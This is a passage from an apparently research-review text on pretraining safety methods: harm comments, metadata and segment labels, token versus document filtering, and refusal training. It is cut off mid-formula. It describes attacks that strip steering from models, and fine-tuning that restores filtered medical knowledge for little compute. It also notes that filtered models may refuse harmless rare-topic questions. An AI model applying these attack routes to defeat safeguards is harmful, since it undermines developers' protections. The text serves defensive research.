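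Models trained with comments resisted attacks better than either the plain or the filtered model. Adding comments throughout pretraining also reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by 18 percentage points compared with the plain model. Adding them only at the end brought no such improvement, although it protected against attacks at least as well. Both commented models trained on the same comments, which makes this a cleaner test of timing than Sam and colleagues' experiment, but the late version needed a final stage with nearly three times as many training steps. Another limitation is that the dilemma scores come from the probabilities of two given options, not from the models' actions.

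As with verdicts, the result depended on post-training. Performance on dilemmas improved only when the example answers expressed the same values in the same style as the comments.

### Label, comment or rewritten text

A label after a harmful passage trains the model to represent the passage so that it is easy to classify. The label stays in the context, so the model also learns what kind of text follows it. A hidden comment can teach a more detailed response, including why something is harmful, without affecting how the model continues the document. With both methods, the model still learns to write the harmful passage. Rewriting the passage prevents this, but the model is never trained on the original wording, so it gets no practice recognising it. It learns instead that the subject normally comes with warnings, which a user's prompt may not contain.

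An experiment by Minder and colleagues suggests that learning to predict the harmful text is useful. When they masked the loss on harmful documents but kept it on the comments, the model did little better than the plain model at choosing actions that fit the list of values. They ran this test only on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, a scale at which some of the method's benefits had not yet appeared.

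The effect of a classifier error also depends on the intervention. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 check 975 documents that SafeLM's classifier had given the highest harm score. It agreed with the score for 2.7% and judged 61% to be benign, including safety data sheets and source code. When a safety data sheet is misclassified, an inserted reflection adds a few dozen unnecessary tokens, a harm tag trains the model to associate such sheets with danger, and a rewrite could replace the handling instructions with a lesson for schoolchildren.

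## Conditioning each segment through a separate input

The tags, verdicts and comments described so far are tokens in the same sequence as the text. A developer can instead give the model its labels through a separate input, which a prompt can't write to. The idea builds on earlier work in which researchers labelled whole documents by source.

### Labels for whole documents

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on sequences that each began with a control code naming the source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or one of 45 Reddit forums. When the code "Horror" preceded the words "A knife", the model continued with a passage that mentioned a scream and a spider, and when the code was "Reviews", it continued with a product review and a rating of 4.0.

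*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to make training more efficient. Its method, MeCo, puts each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text and masks the loss on the domain. MeCo omits the domains for the last 10% of training, because a model trained with them throughout scored five points below an ordinary model when tested without them. With MeCo, a 1.6-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

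The domains also worked as control codes. When Gao and colleagues started samples with en.wikipedia.org, the text became much less toxic, although nobody had labelled any document for toxicity. Random strings worked as well as the real domain names for general ability, as long as each domain always had the same string. The efficiency gain therefore seems to come from marking which documents belong together.

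Later experiments varied the type of label. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce MeCo's gain in their setup, but found one when they put full web addresses before a random 90% of documents throughout training. This gain appeared only when test prompts included five worked examples. Broad topic labels didn't speed up training but were better for steering. Given the label "Fashion & Beauty", with its effect amplified fourfold, a model generated the explanation that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

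In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that a label's effect depends on its level of detail and its position. A fine-grained quality score placed before a document sped up training about as much as a web address did, while a coarse score had no effect. They also put labels after the document and trained the model to predict them, which saved up to 20% of the training tokens. In that position, the coarse quality score did better than the fine one, possibly because predicting the fine score took up too much of the model's capacity. Labels placed after the document work much like the safety verdicts in the last section.

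Large developers have adopted document labels too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open-weight model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example.

### Inferring the kind of text from the context

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues argue that labels can also make a model harder to manipulate. They illustrate this with a corpus from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, a model has to infer the source f from the context, and its prediction is an average over the two possibilities:

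p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

Whoever writes the context can shift the last factor, the model's estimate of the source. If the source f is a separate input, the model predicts from p(next token | context, f), and that estimate no longer affects the prediction.

Suppose an insult comes next at some point in a text 0.1% of the time on Wikipedia and 5% of the time on Reddit. After a neutral opening, the model assigns a 90% probability to the text being from Wikipedia, so the probability of an insult is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. If somebody then adds a few sentences in the style of a Reddit argument, the probability that the text is from Wikipedia falls to 5%, and the probability of an insult rises to about 4.8%, eight times as high. With a "Wikipedia" label, the probability of an insult would be 0.1% in both cases.

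The example assumes that the context affects only the model's inference about the source. In real text, an encyclopedia article can lead up to a quoted insult, so a label blocks only one of the ways the context influences the model.

A trained model may also ignore the label. After several paragraphs of Reddit text, the source is obvious and a label adds little. If the context leaves two kinds of continuation equally likely, a label that identifies the right one lowers the total expected loss on the continuation by 0.69 nats. If the context already makes one of them 99% likely, the label lowers it by 0.06. Ordinary documents are mostly like the second case, so training on them does little to teach the model to rely on labels that conflict with the text.

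Training with labels also gives a model less practice at inferring the kind of text for itself. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at this inference when the prompt was short and had no label. With longer prompts, they were about as good. This may be why the gain from web addresses depended on prompts with worked examples.

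### How the MANCELLE models work

Castillo and colleagues trained two models, MANCELLE-3B and MANCELLE-400M, with about 3 billion and 412 million parameters. Their method labels short segments instead of documents and creates a stronger training incentive to use the labels.

The training text consists of educational web pages split into segments of 128 tokens. The tokens are counted with the tokenizer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that also helps to label the segments. The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject or style, and a language model can describe each one from examples of text that activate it. The autoencoder learns the features during training, so a developer does not have to decide in advance which properties of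 text to label.

This autoencoder has 65,536 features, many of them redundant or hard to interpret. The researchers turned them into labels in three steps:

1. They ran each segment through Gemma on its own, so that its labels would describe nothing but that segment, and recorded the highest activation of each feature on any token.
2. They discarded features that were too rare or too common, along with those that GPT-5.6 Luna judged inconsistent or uninformative. This left 16,261. In a manual check of 150 features, people agreed with the language model about 80% of the time.
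3. They grouped features with similar descriptions and kept the groups that together covered the corpus best, with a limit of about 100 active groups per segment. For MANCELLE-3B, this produced 844 label units.

For each segment, the training program selects up to 48 units that are present and up to 48 that are absent. A separate network, the encoder, processes this selection. The decoder, which reads and writes the text, can use the encoder's output but passes nothing back to the encoder, so text in a prompt can't overwrite a label someone has set.

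To make the labels useful for prediction, the program cuts the text at 15% of segment boundaries and shuffles the continuations, a step called splicing. A passage about beekeeping might run straight into one about mortgages. The earlier text then does little to help predict the next segment, but the labels still describe it. At these cuts, the "absent" units are those that were strongest in the original continuation relative to the new one, so the labels mark as absent what the context would suggest. In a test at the 400M scale, splicing increased steering strength by 12% at the highest setting without reducing fluency.

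The decoder trains with the ordinary next-token loss on every segment. It also learns to predict the next segment's labels from the text so far, an auxiliary task with a weight of 0.1. The model needs these predictions during generation because the next segment hasn't been written yet and can't be labeled. It predicts the segment's labels, feeds them to the encoder, writes the segment and repeats. To steer the model, a user blends the predicted labels with labels for a chosen concept, or replaces them entirely at full strength. The concept's labels can come from example texts or a one-sentence description.

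### Labels that change within a document

A document label stays the same throughout the document, and the text normally matches it. A model trained on such labels learns to continue Reddit text under a Reddit label, but it never has to switch to another kind of text because the label has changed. Segment labels can change within a document, for example when a science article moves to a patient's story halfway through. The model can then learn that the kind of text may change at any segment boundary and that the label signals the change. Steering creates much the same situation, because the label specifies a different kind of text from the conversation so far.

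The sentence tags in the 2023 experiments could also change within a document, but they only distinguished "good" from "bad". An input with hundreds of units can describe both the next segment's topic and whether it is acceptable.

This advantage of segments is plausible but untested. Castillo and colleagues chose the segment length to limit memory use and training time, and they report no comparison with other lengths or with one label per document.

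### Steering strength and hostile prompts

The researchers tested steering on AxBench, a public benchmark. Models answered ten everyday instructions while steered towards each of 100 concepts, such as rental services. GPT-5.6 Luna scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. Its scores for the concept's presence matched human scores only 60% of the time, but people agreed with one another even less often, 54% of the time.

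Three attacks, run on the first 50 concepts, then added text to the instruction to try to remove the concept from the answers. In the suffix search, a language model proposed up to eight wordings per concept. In the trained attack, another model was trained with reinforcement learning to write suffixes. The last attack, which requires access to the target model's weights, optimised four artificial tokens that need not correspond to real words.

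The comparison models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had trained on far more text, and Pythia-2.8B, which is closer to MANCELLE-3B in training. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia on the same conversations as MANCELLE-3B, except for 361,000 steered ones, in which GPT-4.1-mini worked an unrelated concept into each answer. They then trained a second version of Pythia on the steered conversations too, with the concept named in the prompt. The table gives fluency before the attacks, and the concept score before and after them.

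| Model and steering method | Fluency | Concept | After suffix search | After trained attack | After artificial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from examples | 0.97 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
| MANCELLE-3B, labels from a description | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, prompt | 1.57 | 1.19 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, prompt | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
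| Pythia trained on steered conversations, prompt | 1.08 | 1.61 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |

Unsteered answers score just under 0.3 for the concept, so either text-based attack undid nearly all of Qwen's steering, while MANCELLE-3B kept most of its steering. But Qwen's answers were much more fluent.

The second version of Pythia is the most informative comparison. It steered more strongly than MANCELLE-3B, and still did after the suffix search, so much of the steering strength can come from post-training on steered conversations. MANCELLE-3B resisted the other two attacks better. Among concepts each model expressed clearly and fluently, the trained attacker removed 21 of 47 from this version of Pythia and 2 of 37 from MANCELLE-3B. But the two models also differ in pretraining data and architecture, so the separate input may not account for the whole difference.

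MANCELLE-400M has a better-matched baseline, a 399-million-parameter decoder-only model trained on the same documents. It reached a concept score of 1.51 with a fluency of 0.85. The baseline's best fluent result was a concept score of 0.93 with a fluency of 0.98, and it required a separate fine-tuning run for each concept. Another method raised the baseline's concept score to 1.43 but reduced its fluency to 0.05. After the attacks, MANCELLE-400M still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, while the baseline never scored above 0.83.

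This comparison also has a gap, because the baseline trained on the steered conversations without any input identifying the concept behind each answer. It therefore could not learn to follow a named concept, the ability that made Pythia so much easier to steer. A matched model with the concept in its prompt would show more clearly what the separate input adds.

The attacks also tested MANCELLE-3B only at full strength, where the chosen concept fixes the labels for the answer. In normal use the model predicts its own labels from the text, so whoever writes the prompt regains some influence over them. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, though they expect that doing so would require access to the weights.

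### Costs and limits

Labelling takes a lot of compute. It took only 5% to 10% of the compute budget for MANCELLE-3B because the model was trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. For a model trained on each document once, labelling would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

The effect on general ability is harder to judge. On MMLU, an exam in many subjects, MANCELLE-3B scored 35.0% and the first version of Pythia 38.6%. The researchers attribute the small overall deficit to the repeated data. The gap was larger at the smaller scale. MANCELLE-400M scored 20.8% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the baseline scored 30.0%. On a test of writing Python programs, MANCELLE-400M scored 1.2% and the baseline 10.4%. Repetition doesn't explain these gaps, because the baseline repeated the same documents. Splitting a small model's parameters between an encoder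 and a decoder may leave too few for the text itself, though the larger model seems less affected.

Access to the model's internals defeats much of the protection. MANCELLE-3B's concept score fell from 1.33 to 0.38 when the artificial tokens could also write directly into 14 of the decoder's layers. Subtracting a concept's direction from the model's internal activity weakened this steering about as much as it weakened other steering methods. The study did not test adversarial fine-tuning.

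Most of the experiments steer the model towards harmless subjects, while a developer concerned about safety would more often want to steer it away from something. In a smaller test, reversing the labels for a concept suppressed it. But describing in words what the model should avoid made the concept more likely to appear, apparently because the description activated the units it was meant to turn off. None of the tests measured toxic or dangerous output.

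As with the "good" and "bad" tags, the model still learns to write any unwanted text in the corpus, and whoever controls the labels can make the model produce it. The auxiliary task also trains the model to predict when such text will appear.

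## Filtering tokens against filtering documents: the medical-knowledge experiment

Methods that use tags, verdicts or segment labels train a model on the unwanted text and then try to control when it writes more of it. Filtering withholds the text from training, and the biology filters described earlier withheld whole documents. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested whether withholding single tokens works better. It is the most direct published comparison of units because it applies document and token filtering to the same corpus and target domain, at several model sizes.

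### Medicine as the target

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the domain to keep out of the model. Small models have few dangerous capabilities whatever they train on, so an experiment at that scale needs a harmless subject that they can learn well enough for filtering to have a visible effect. Medicine also has established exams, and biology is similar enough that testing the model on it can show whether a filter damages knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

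They defined medicine mostly by the topics in those exams. The definition included diagnoses, treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, epidemiology, public health or childcare. The filter therefore matches its tests more closely than a filter for a less clearly defined danger would.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared ordinary training with document filtering, token masking and token removal. Token removal masks the flagged tokens and also replaces them with a placeholder. For the reason given in the first section, document filtering and token masking differ only in the unit and the classifier used for it.

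The unit of filtering was likely to matter on this corpus. The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, and in 37% of documents it classified more than a tenth of the tokens as medical. A document filter therefore leaves medical words in most of the documents it keeps, even though about half of the text it discards is benign.

Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering at different strengths. They trained models of 521 million parameters and varied the classifiers' thresholds so that the filters withheld between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering could worsen a model's predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did, while doing less damage to its predictions of the text the researchers wanted to keep.

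### Compute slowdown

A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford converted it into training compute. Their measure, compute slowdown, takes four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes, and plot their loss on held-out medical text against the compute used to train them. On logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line.
2. Measure the medical loss of a filtered model trained with compute C.
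3. Find the point on the line where an unfiltered model would have the same loss, and call its compute C₀.
4. Divide C by C₀.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. If training data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size. On that assumption, the model with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the model with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million. Since 22 million is below the smallest size in the series, the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating the baseline's line below the measured sizes.

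The slowdown grew with model size because the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly as compute increased. Suppose the unfiltered loss follows a·C^(−α) and the filtered loss follows b·C^(−β), with β smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

If β were half of α, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by ten.

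The numbers get so large because of the exponent in the formula. At any given compute, the slowdown is the ratio of the two losses raised to the power 1/α, and α is small because loss falls slowly with compute. With an illustrative α of 0.1, a 10% higher loss means a 2.6-fold slowdown, and twice the loss means a 1,024-fold slowdown. The losses behind the 7,000-fold and 30-fold slowdowns therefore differ much less than the slowdowns themselves.

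Measuring loss on medical text also favours masking, because this loss reflects how well a model produces medical words, and masking removes the training to produce them. A masked model may have learned a good deal about what a medical word implies for the rest of a sentence and still have a high loss on the word itself. Exams and fine-tuning attacks are better tests of what such a model has learned.

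Two later studies also found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with target domains that included virology and cybersecurity. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the excluded domains and stayed small on the rest. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can learn from any text. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their further improvement on a subject comes from text about that subject, which a filtered model lacks. In the protein-sequence experiment described earlier, the unfiltered models also gained more from added size than the filtered ones did.

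Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through training to begin masking made it about ten times less effective. This evidence suggests that filtering only the midtraining data would achieve little. They also point out that a company that keeps its weights private could train a filtered model for the public, then train it further on the removed material to make a version for trusted users, rather than starting again.

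### Exams and open questions

Rathi and Radford trained the models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions to prepare them for the format before testing them on exams. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. The models with token filtering scored lower than the one with document filtering on MedQA-USMLE and the medical part of MMLU, but about the same on the subjects that filtering was meant to preserve. Compared with ordinary training, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other non-medical subjects.

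Scores near chance can't separate methods well, because they can't fall much further. Open questions allow scores to differ more. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on 460,000 example conversations and asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that the public searches for. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was factually correct, relevant and written in fluent English.

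Token filtering reduced correct answers by a factor of up to 20, and relevant and coherent answers by a factor of about three, according to the figure caption. The paper's main text gives different factors, so the sizes are best taken as approximate. It is clearer that document filtering also made the answers worse, but by less than token filtering did. The judge could mark an answer correct if it was true but did not address the question. On everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one, although that test used a single training run of each.

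The printed answers show more clearly what medical knowledge the filtered models lack. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly described contaminated food and the bacterium's toxin. The model with document filtering also gave food as the source but listed the wrong microbes, such as *Salmonella*. The model with token masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one with token removal described it as the formation of a new cell by cell division. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models answered at least partly as if "cold" meant low temperature.

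A model that confidently explains botulism as a consequence of bullying is useless to a poisoner, but it could mislead a member of the public. A developer who removes a subject from a model would therefore want it to decline questions on that subject, which requires some further training.

### Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning

Rathi and Radford then simulated an attacker who has the weights. They fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did before any fine-tuning. For comparison, they included RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a method for removing knowledge from a trained model. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on medical text towards a random direction and is meant to leave its activity on other text unchanged.

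The table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed, with RMU set to 1.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

RMU came last, although its medical loss before the attack was the highest, at about three times that of the model with token removal. Most of that loss disappeared within a few steps, as it did with circuit breaking in the biology experiment, whereas the filtered models improved gradually.

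The table also roughly separates the effect of the unit from the effect of the action. Masking tokens instead of documents doubled the attacker's work, and removing tokens instead of masking them multiplied it by a further factor of about four. By this measure, most of the advantage of token removal over document filtering came from hiding the words from the model, and a smaller part came from deciding token by token. The paper's comparison of filters at different strengths, however, concerns the trade-off with wanted ability, where the finer unit has an obvious advantage because it discards less.

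The attack still requires little training. A slowdown of 7,000 measures how much pretraining was wasted as far as medicine is concerned, and an attacker doesn't necessarily have to repeat that pretraining. In a later replication with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 230,000 PubMed tokens to close the gap after token removal, 2.16 times as many as after document filtering. The test may account for part of this speed. None of the models had trained specifically on journal articles, so an attacked model can recover some of the difference by learning their style and vocabulary without learning much medicine.

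Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, and that this share fell faster for RMU than for filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports the opposite for filtering, with the share rising as models grew. Some of the disagreement may arise because language-model experiments of this kind usually train larger models on more data, which increases the denominator, whereas the protein models all trained on the same number of tokens. Restoring even the largest protein model cost no more than about $80 in computing time.

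### What a model learns from masked words

If a classifier flags only the word "diabetic" in the sentence "He is diabetic, so he carries sweets on long walks", masking that word does not stop it from affecting training, because it can still help the model predict later words, in this case "sweets". Over many such sentences, the model could learn that diabetic people carry sugar, inject themselves and have their eyes checked, all from predicting words that the classifier did not flag.

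Under removal, the sentence reads "He is [hidden], so he carries sweets on long walks". The model learns only that some hidden condition goes with carrying sweets. Removal also leaves the corpus full of gaps, which could in principle make the model worse at ordinary language.

In these experiments, the models trained with removal and masking did about equally well on the retained subjects, so removal had little downside. The fine-tuning results suggest that its benefit was larger. An attacker who starts from a masked model has to teach it to say things about words it already represents, while one who starts from a model trained with removal also has to teach it what the words mean. Part of the difference may have another explanation. The model trained with removal has rarely seen an unbroken medical sentence, so some of the fine-tuning may go into getting it used to text without placeholders.

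Rathi and Radford connect the risk of masking to research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from its training data that no single text states. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Berglund and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot that speaks German, and the model answered in German when prompted as that chatbot. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions the related finding that a model fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour when asked.

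*Connecting the Dots* (2024) contains the most relevant experiment for filtering. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could reconstruct a censored fact from hints. They gave five real cities invented names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction from each one to known cities. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised. The training text didn't include the hidden cities' real names or any other information about them.

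When asked afterwards which city "City 50337" was, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a 57% probability. Putting up to 200 of the same statements in the prompt without fine-tuning did not work, which suggests that the model made the inference during training rather than while answering.

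Other tasks required more evidence. In one, the model saw the results of single coin flips and had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Doing that with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Absolute accuracy was low, but the probabilities leaned toward the correct answer in 30 of 32 fine-tuned models.

The researchers doubted that models of that time could do the same with dangerous knowledge. Performance varied a lot, and the models failed to infer some of the more complicated functions. The training sets also consisted entirely of relevant hints, whereas in a real corpus the hints are scattered among billions of unrelated pages. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, and today's models are far more capable than either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still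 lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

Models could make this kind of inference whatever the unit of filtering, since the statements about "City 50337" would pass a document filter as easily as a token filter. Masking makes the inference easier, because the flagged word remains available to connect the hints, just as the name "City 50337" did. Removal takes that word away, but one of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks shows that a connecting word isn't always necessary. In it, models learned to predict the outputs of two unnamed arithmetic functions and could then identify the pair more often than chance.

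Document filtering deletes the pages with the densest hints about medicine, but it leaves occasional medical sentences in other documents intact, including the words that token filtering would remove. In Rathi and Radford's results, these sentences undermined filtering more than the hints that token removal left behind. That might change with a model much better at inferring medical knowledge from hints.

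### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Toxicity filters tend to make models worse at recognising toxic text, so one might expect a model trained without medical text to be bad at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this on their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models. They fine-tuned each model to refuse HealthSearchQA questions in one sentence and to answer Alpaca's everyday instructions normally. They then tested the models on new questions from both sets, repeating the experiment with three random seeds.

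| Pretraining | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of everyday instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | twice the unfiltered model's rate | no notable increase |
| Token masking | slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | almost none |
| Document filtering | only slightly more than for everyday instructions | many |

The model with document filtering had learned to refuse, but not which instructions to refuse. This result depends partly on the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to output a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the model with document filtering seldom refused everyday instructions, and it refused medical ones only slightly less often than the unfiltered model did. Token removal again did clearly best, and masking matched the unfiltered model.

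Their explanation is that, in refusal training, a filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't, which is easier than recognising medicine. A toxicity filter doesn't create such a boundary, because insults mostly consist of ordinary words that the model has seen many times in other contexts. The model then has to judge how the words are used, having seen few examples of toxic use.

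This account also fits the differences between the three filters, although Rathi and Radford don't test it that way. Removal gives the sharpest boundary because the flagged words hardly appear in the model's training data, even as context. Masking blurs the boundary, and the masked model behaved much like the unfiltered one. Document filtering leaves medical words in most of the remaining documents, so many of those words are neither familiar nor entirely new to the model.

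Rathi and Radford checked the idea with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes on the filtered models could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on the unfiltered model, and the gap was smaller for larger models. They then tested whether probes could distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. On models of 61 million parameters, probes did substantially worse on this task after token filtering than after ordinary training or document filtering.

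So a developer could teach such a model to refuse everything about medicine, but would struggle to make it refuse questions on one branch of medicine and help with another. This matters for dangerous biology, where a developer may want the model to discuss flu vaccines but decline to discuss making a virus more transmissible. If the model refuses because the words are unfamiliar, it could also refuse harmless questions on other rare subjects, and everyday instructions would seldom reveal this.

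### Labelling single tokens

A token filter needs a label for every token, but no large web corpus comes with its medical words marked. Labelling a whole corpus with a strong language model would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample automatically and trained a small classifier on it.

They made the labels with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that also supplied the segment labels in the last section. This one breaks down the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, into about 16,000 features. The procedure had four steps:

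1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the description whether the feature was medical. After dropping features whose descriptions scored poorly in an automatic check, Rathi and Radford had 600.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four or more standard deviations above their average.
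3. They also labelled any token next to a medical one if at least one medical feature responded to it at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.
4. They transferred the labels from Gemma's tokens to those of their own models, which divide words differently. If any part of a new token was medical, the whole token counted as medical.

Requiring two features in the second step guards against wrong feature descriptions and against features that also respond to non-medical text. The third step extends the labels from keywords to phrases. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" is likely to pass the strict test, but the instruction is the whole phrase. So although the method withholds individual tokens, which ones it withholds depends partly on the spans they belong to.

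The labels cover parts of 128,000 documents, of which about three quarters are academic papers and the rest are web pages. The classifier was trained on 8.2 million tokens from these documents, half of them medical.

Whether a word is medical often depends on what comes after it. "Virus" could begin a sentence about influenza or computers, and an ordinary language model reads only from left to right. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, and gave the classifier the internal activity of both. The classifier is a linear probe, which they preferred to fine-tuning the models because it is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in noisy labels.

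| Model under the classifier | F1 on web pages |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, 395 million parameters | 0.812 |
| One small model that reads in both directions | 0.834 |
| A forward and a backward model, 61M version | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the training text from PubMed | 0.877 |
| 113M version | 0.885 |
| 224M version | 0.894 |

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large for their biology filter. Smaller models trained for the purpose did better here, and the pair of one-directional models brought the largest single improvement. Training on PubMed text helped slightly on a second test set but not on this one.

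When Rathi and Radford filtered with each of these classifiers, always withholding 20% of tokens, the more accurate classifiers filtered better. Test scores predicted filtering performance better here than in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, probably because Rathi and Radford tested on pages from the corpus they meant to filter rather than on synthetic documents.

### How much labelling errors matter

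Even the best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To see what further errors would do, Rathi and Radford reversed a random share of its decisions. If the classifier is right with probability a and they reverse a share r of its labels, the error rate becomes

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If a filter is 89% accurate, reversing a tenth of the labels raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The compute slowdown fell steeply with the first additional errors and then levelled off. A small drop in accuracy therefore weakens a filter most when it makes few errors, because the model learns something it would otherwise lack from even a few missed passages.

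Some classifier errors are probably worse than random reversals, which thin out every medical topic to the same degree. A real classifier may overlook one topic entirely, and the model would then learn it in full. Roland and colleagues tested a different kind of large gap by leaving half of their training data unlabelled and treating it as harmless. The filtered model then predicted text in the excluded domains as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training.

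A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it filters more text. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters with increasing shares of the corpus masked. An aggressive filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the rest. Larger models could learn the retained subjects from what remained, but they still could not learn medicine. However, filtering made every model worse at predicting retained text, and the most aggressive filters had the largest effect. The method suits developers with spare compute.

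A filter can act on individual tokens without being trained on token-level labels. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or whole documents, and each token received the label of the text containing it. A classifier trained on these labels still learned to judge tokens individually. Both "the" and "catheter" occur in medical documents, but "the" is just as common elsewhere, so only "catheter" is evidence of medical content. Filters based on the coarser labels still worked, but they were slightly worse than the one based on token labels, and fell further behind in larger models.

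Besides sparing more benign text, token classifiers learned better from weak teachers. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier on a very small model, of 13 million parameters, and used its imperfect labels to train a larger one. The larger token classifier outperformed its teacher, while larger document classifiers trained the same way were consistently worse than theirs. One possible reason is that a document supplies hundreds of token labels, whose errors partly cancel out, but only one document label.

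### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Medicine is a large, well-defined subject with its own vocabulary, which helps at every stage of this experiment. An autoencoder has hundreds of features for medicine, a classifier can identify many medical words without context, and exams can measure what the model has lost. Offensive hacking, by contrast, shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary programming, so a token filter would find few words to remove that programmers don't also need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI, notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

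Rathi and Radford also distinguish knowledge from capability. Their classifier flags tokens about medicine, but an ideal filter would flag tokens that make a model better at it. Some text may teach a useful skill without mentioning medicine, and content labels will miss it. They suggest selecting text by its measured influence on a trained model, which is much harder to compute.

The results also may not hold for larger models. The largest models in the experiment have 1.8 billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the models that would raise concern, and the slowdown may not keep growing steadily with size. Rathi and Radford suggest the trend could even reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses, or from pages that a search tool puts in its context. Roland and colleagues found that the favourable trend continues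 up to 5 billion parameters for filters that remove whole documents, but nobody has published the same comparison for token removal at that size.

Labelling may also become harder. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 2 9B had far more medical knowledge than any of the models whose training data they helped to label. A developer training the most capable model in existence would have to rely on weaker labellers, so the result on weak teachers matters more than its small scale suggests.

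## Masking the loss on toxic sentences and on names

In the medical experiment, a masked word could still help the model predict later ones, which was a drawback. With insults and hate speech, a developer may want this effect. A chatbot has to notice when a user is abusive, and a moderation system has to recognise abuse in posts, but neither should write abuse itself.

Wang and colleagues based a training method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), on this difference. They tried it on toxic sentences and then on the names of invented authors.

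### Sentence labels and token losses

SLUNG gives each token xᵢ a label lᵢ, which is 1 if the model should not learn to write that token and 0 otherwise. The loss for a document is

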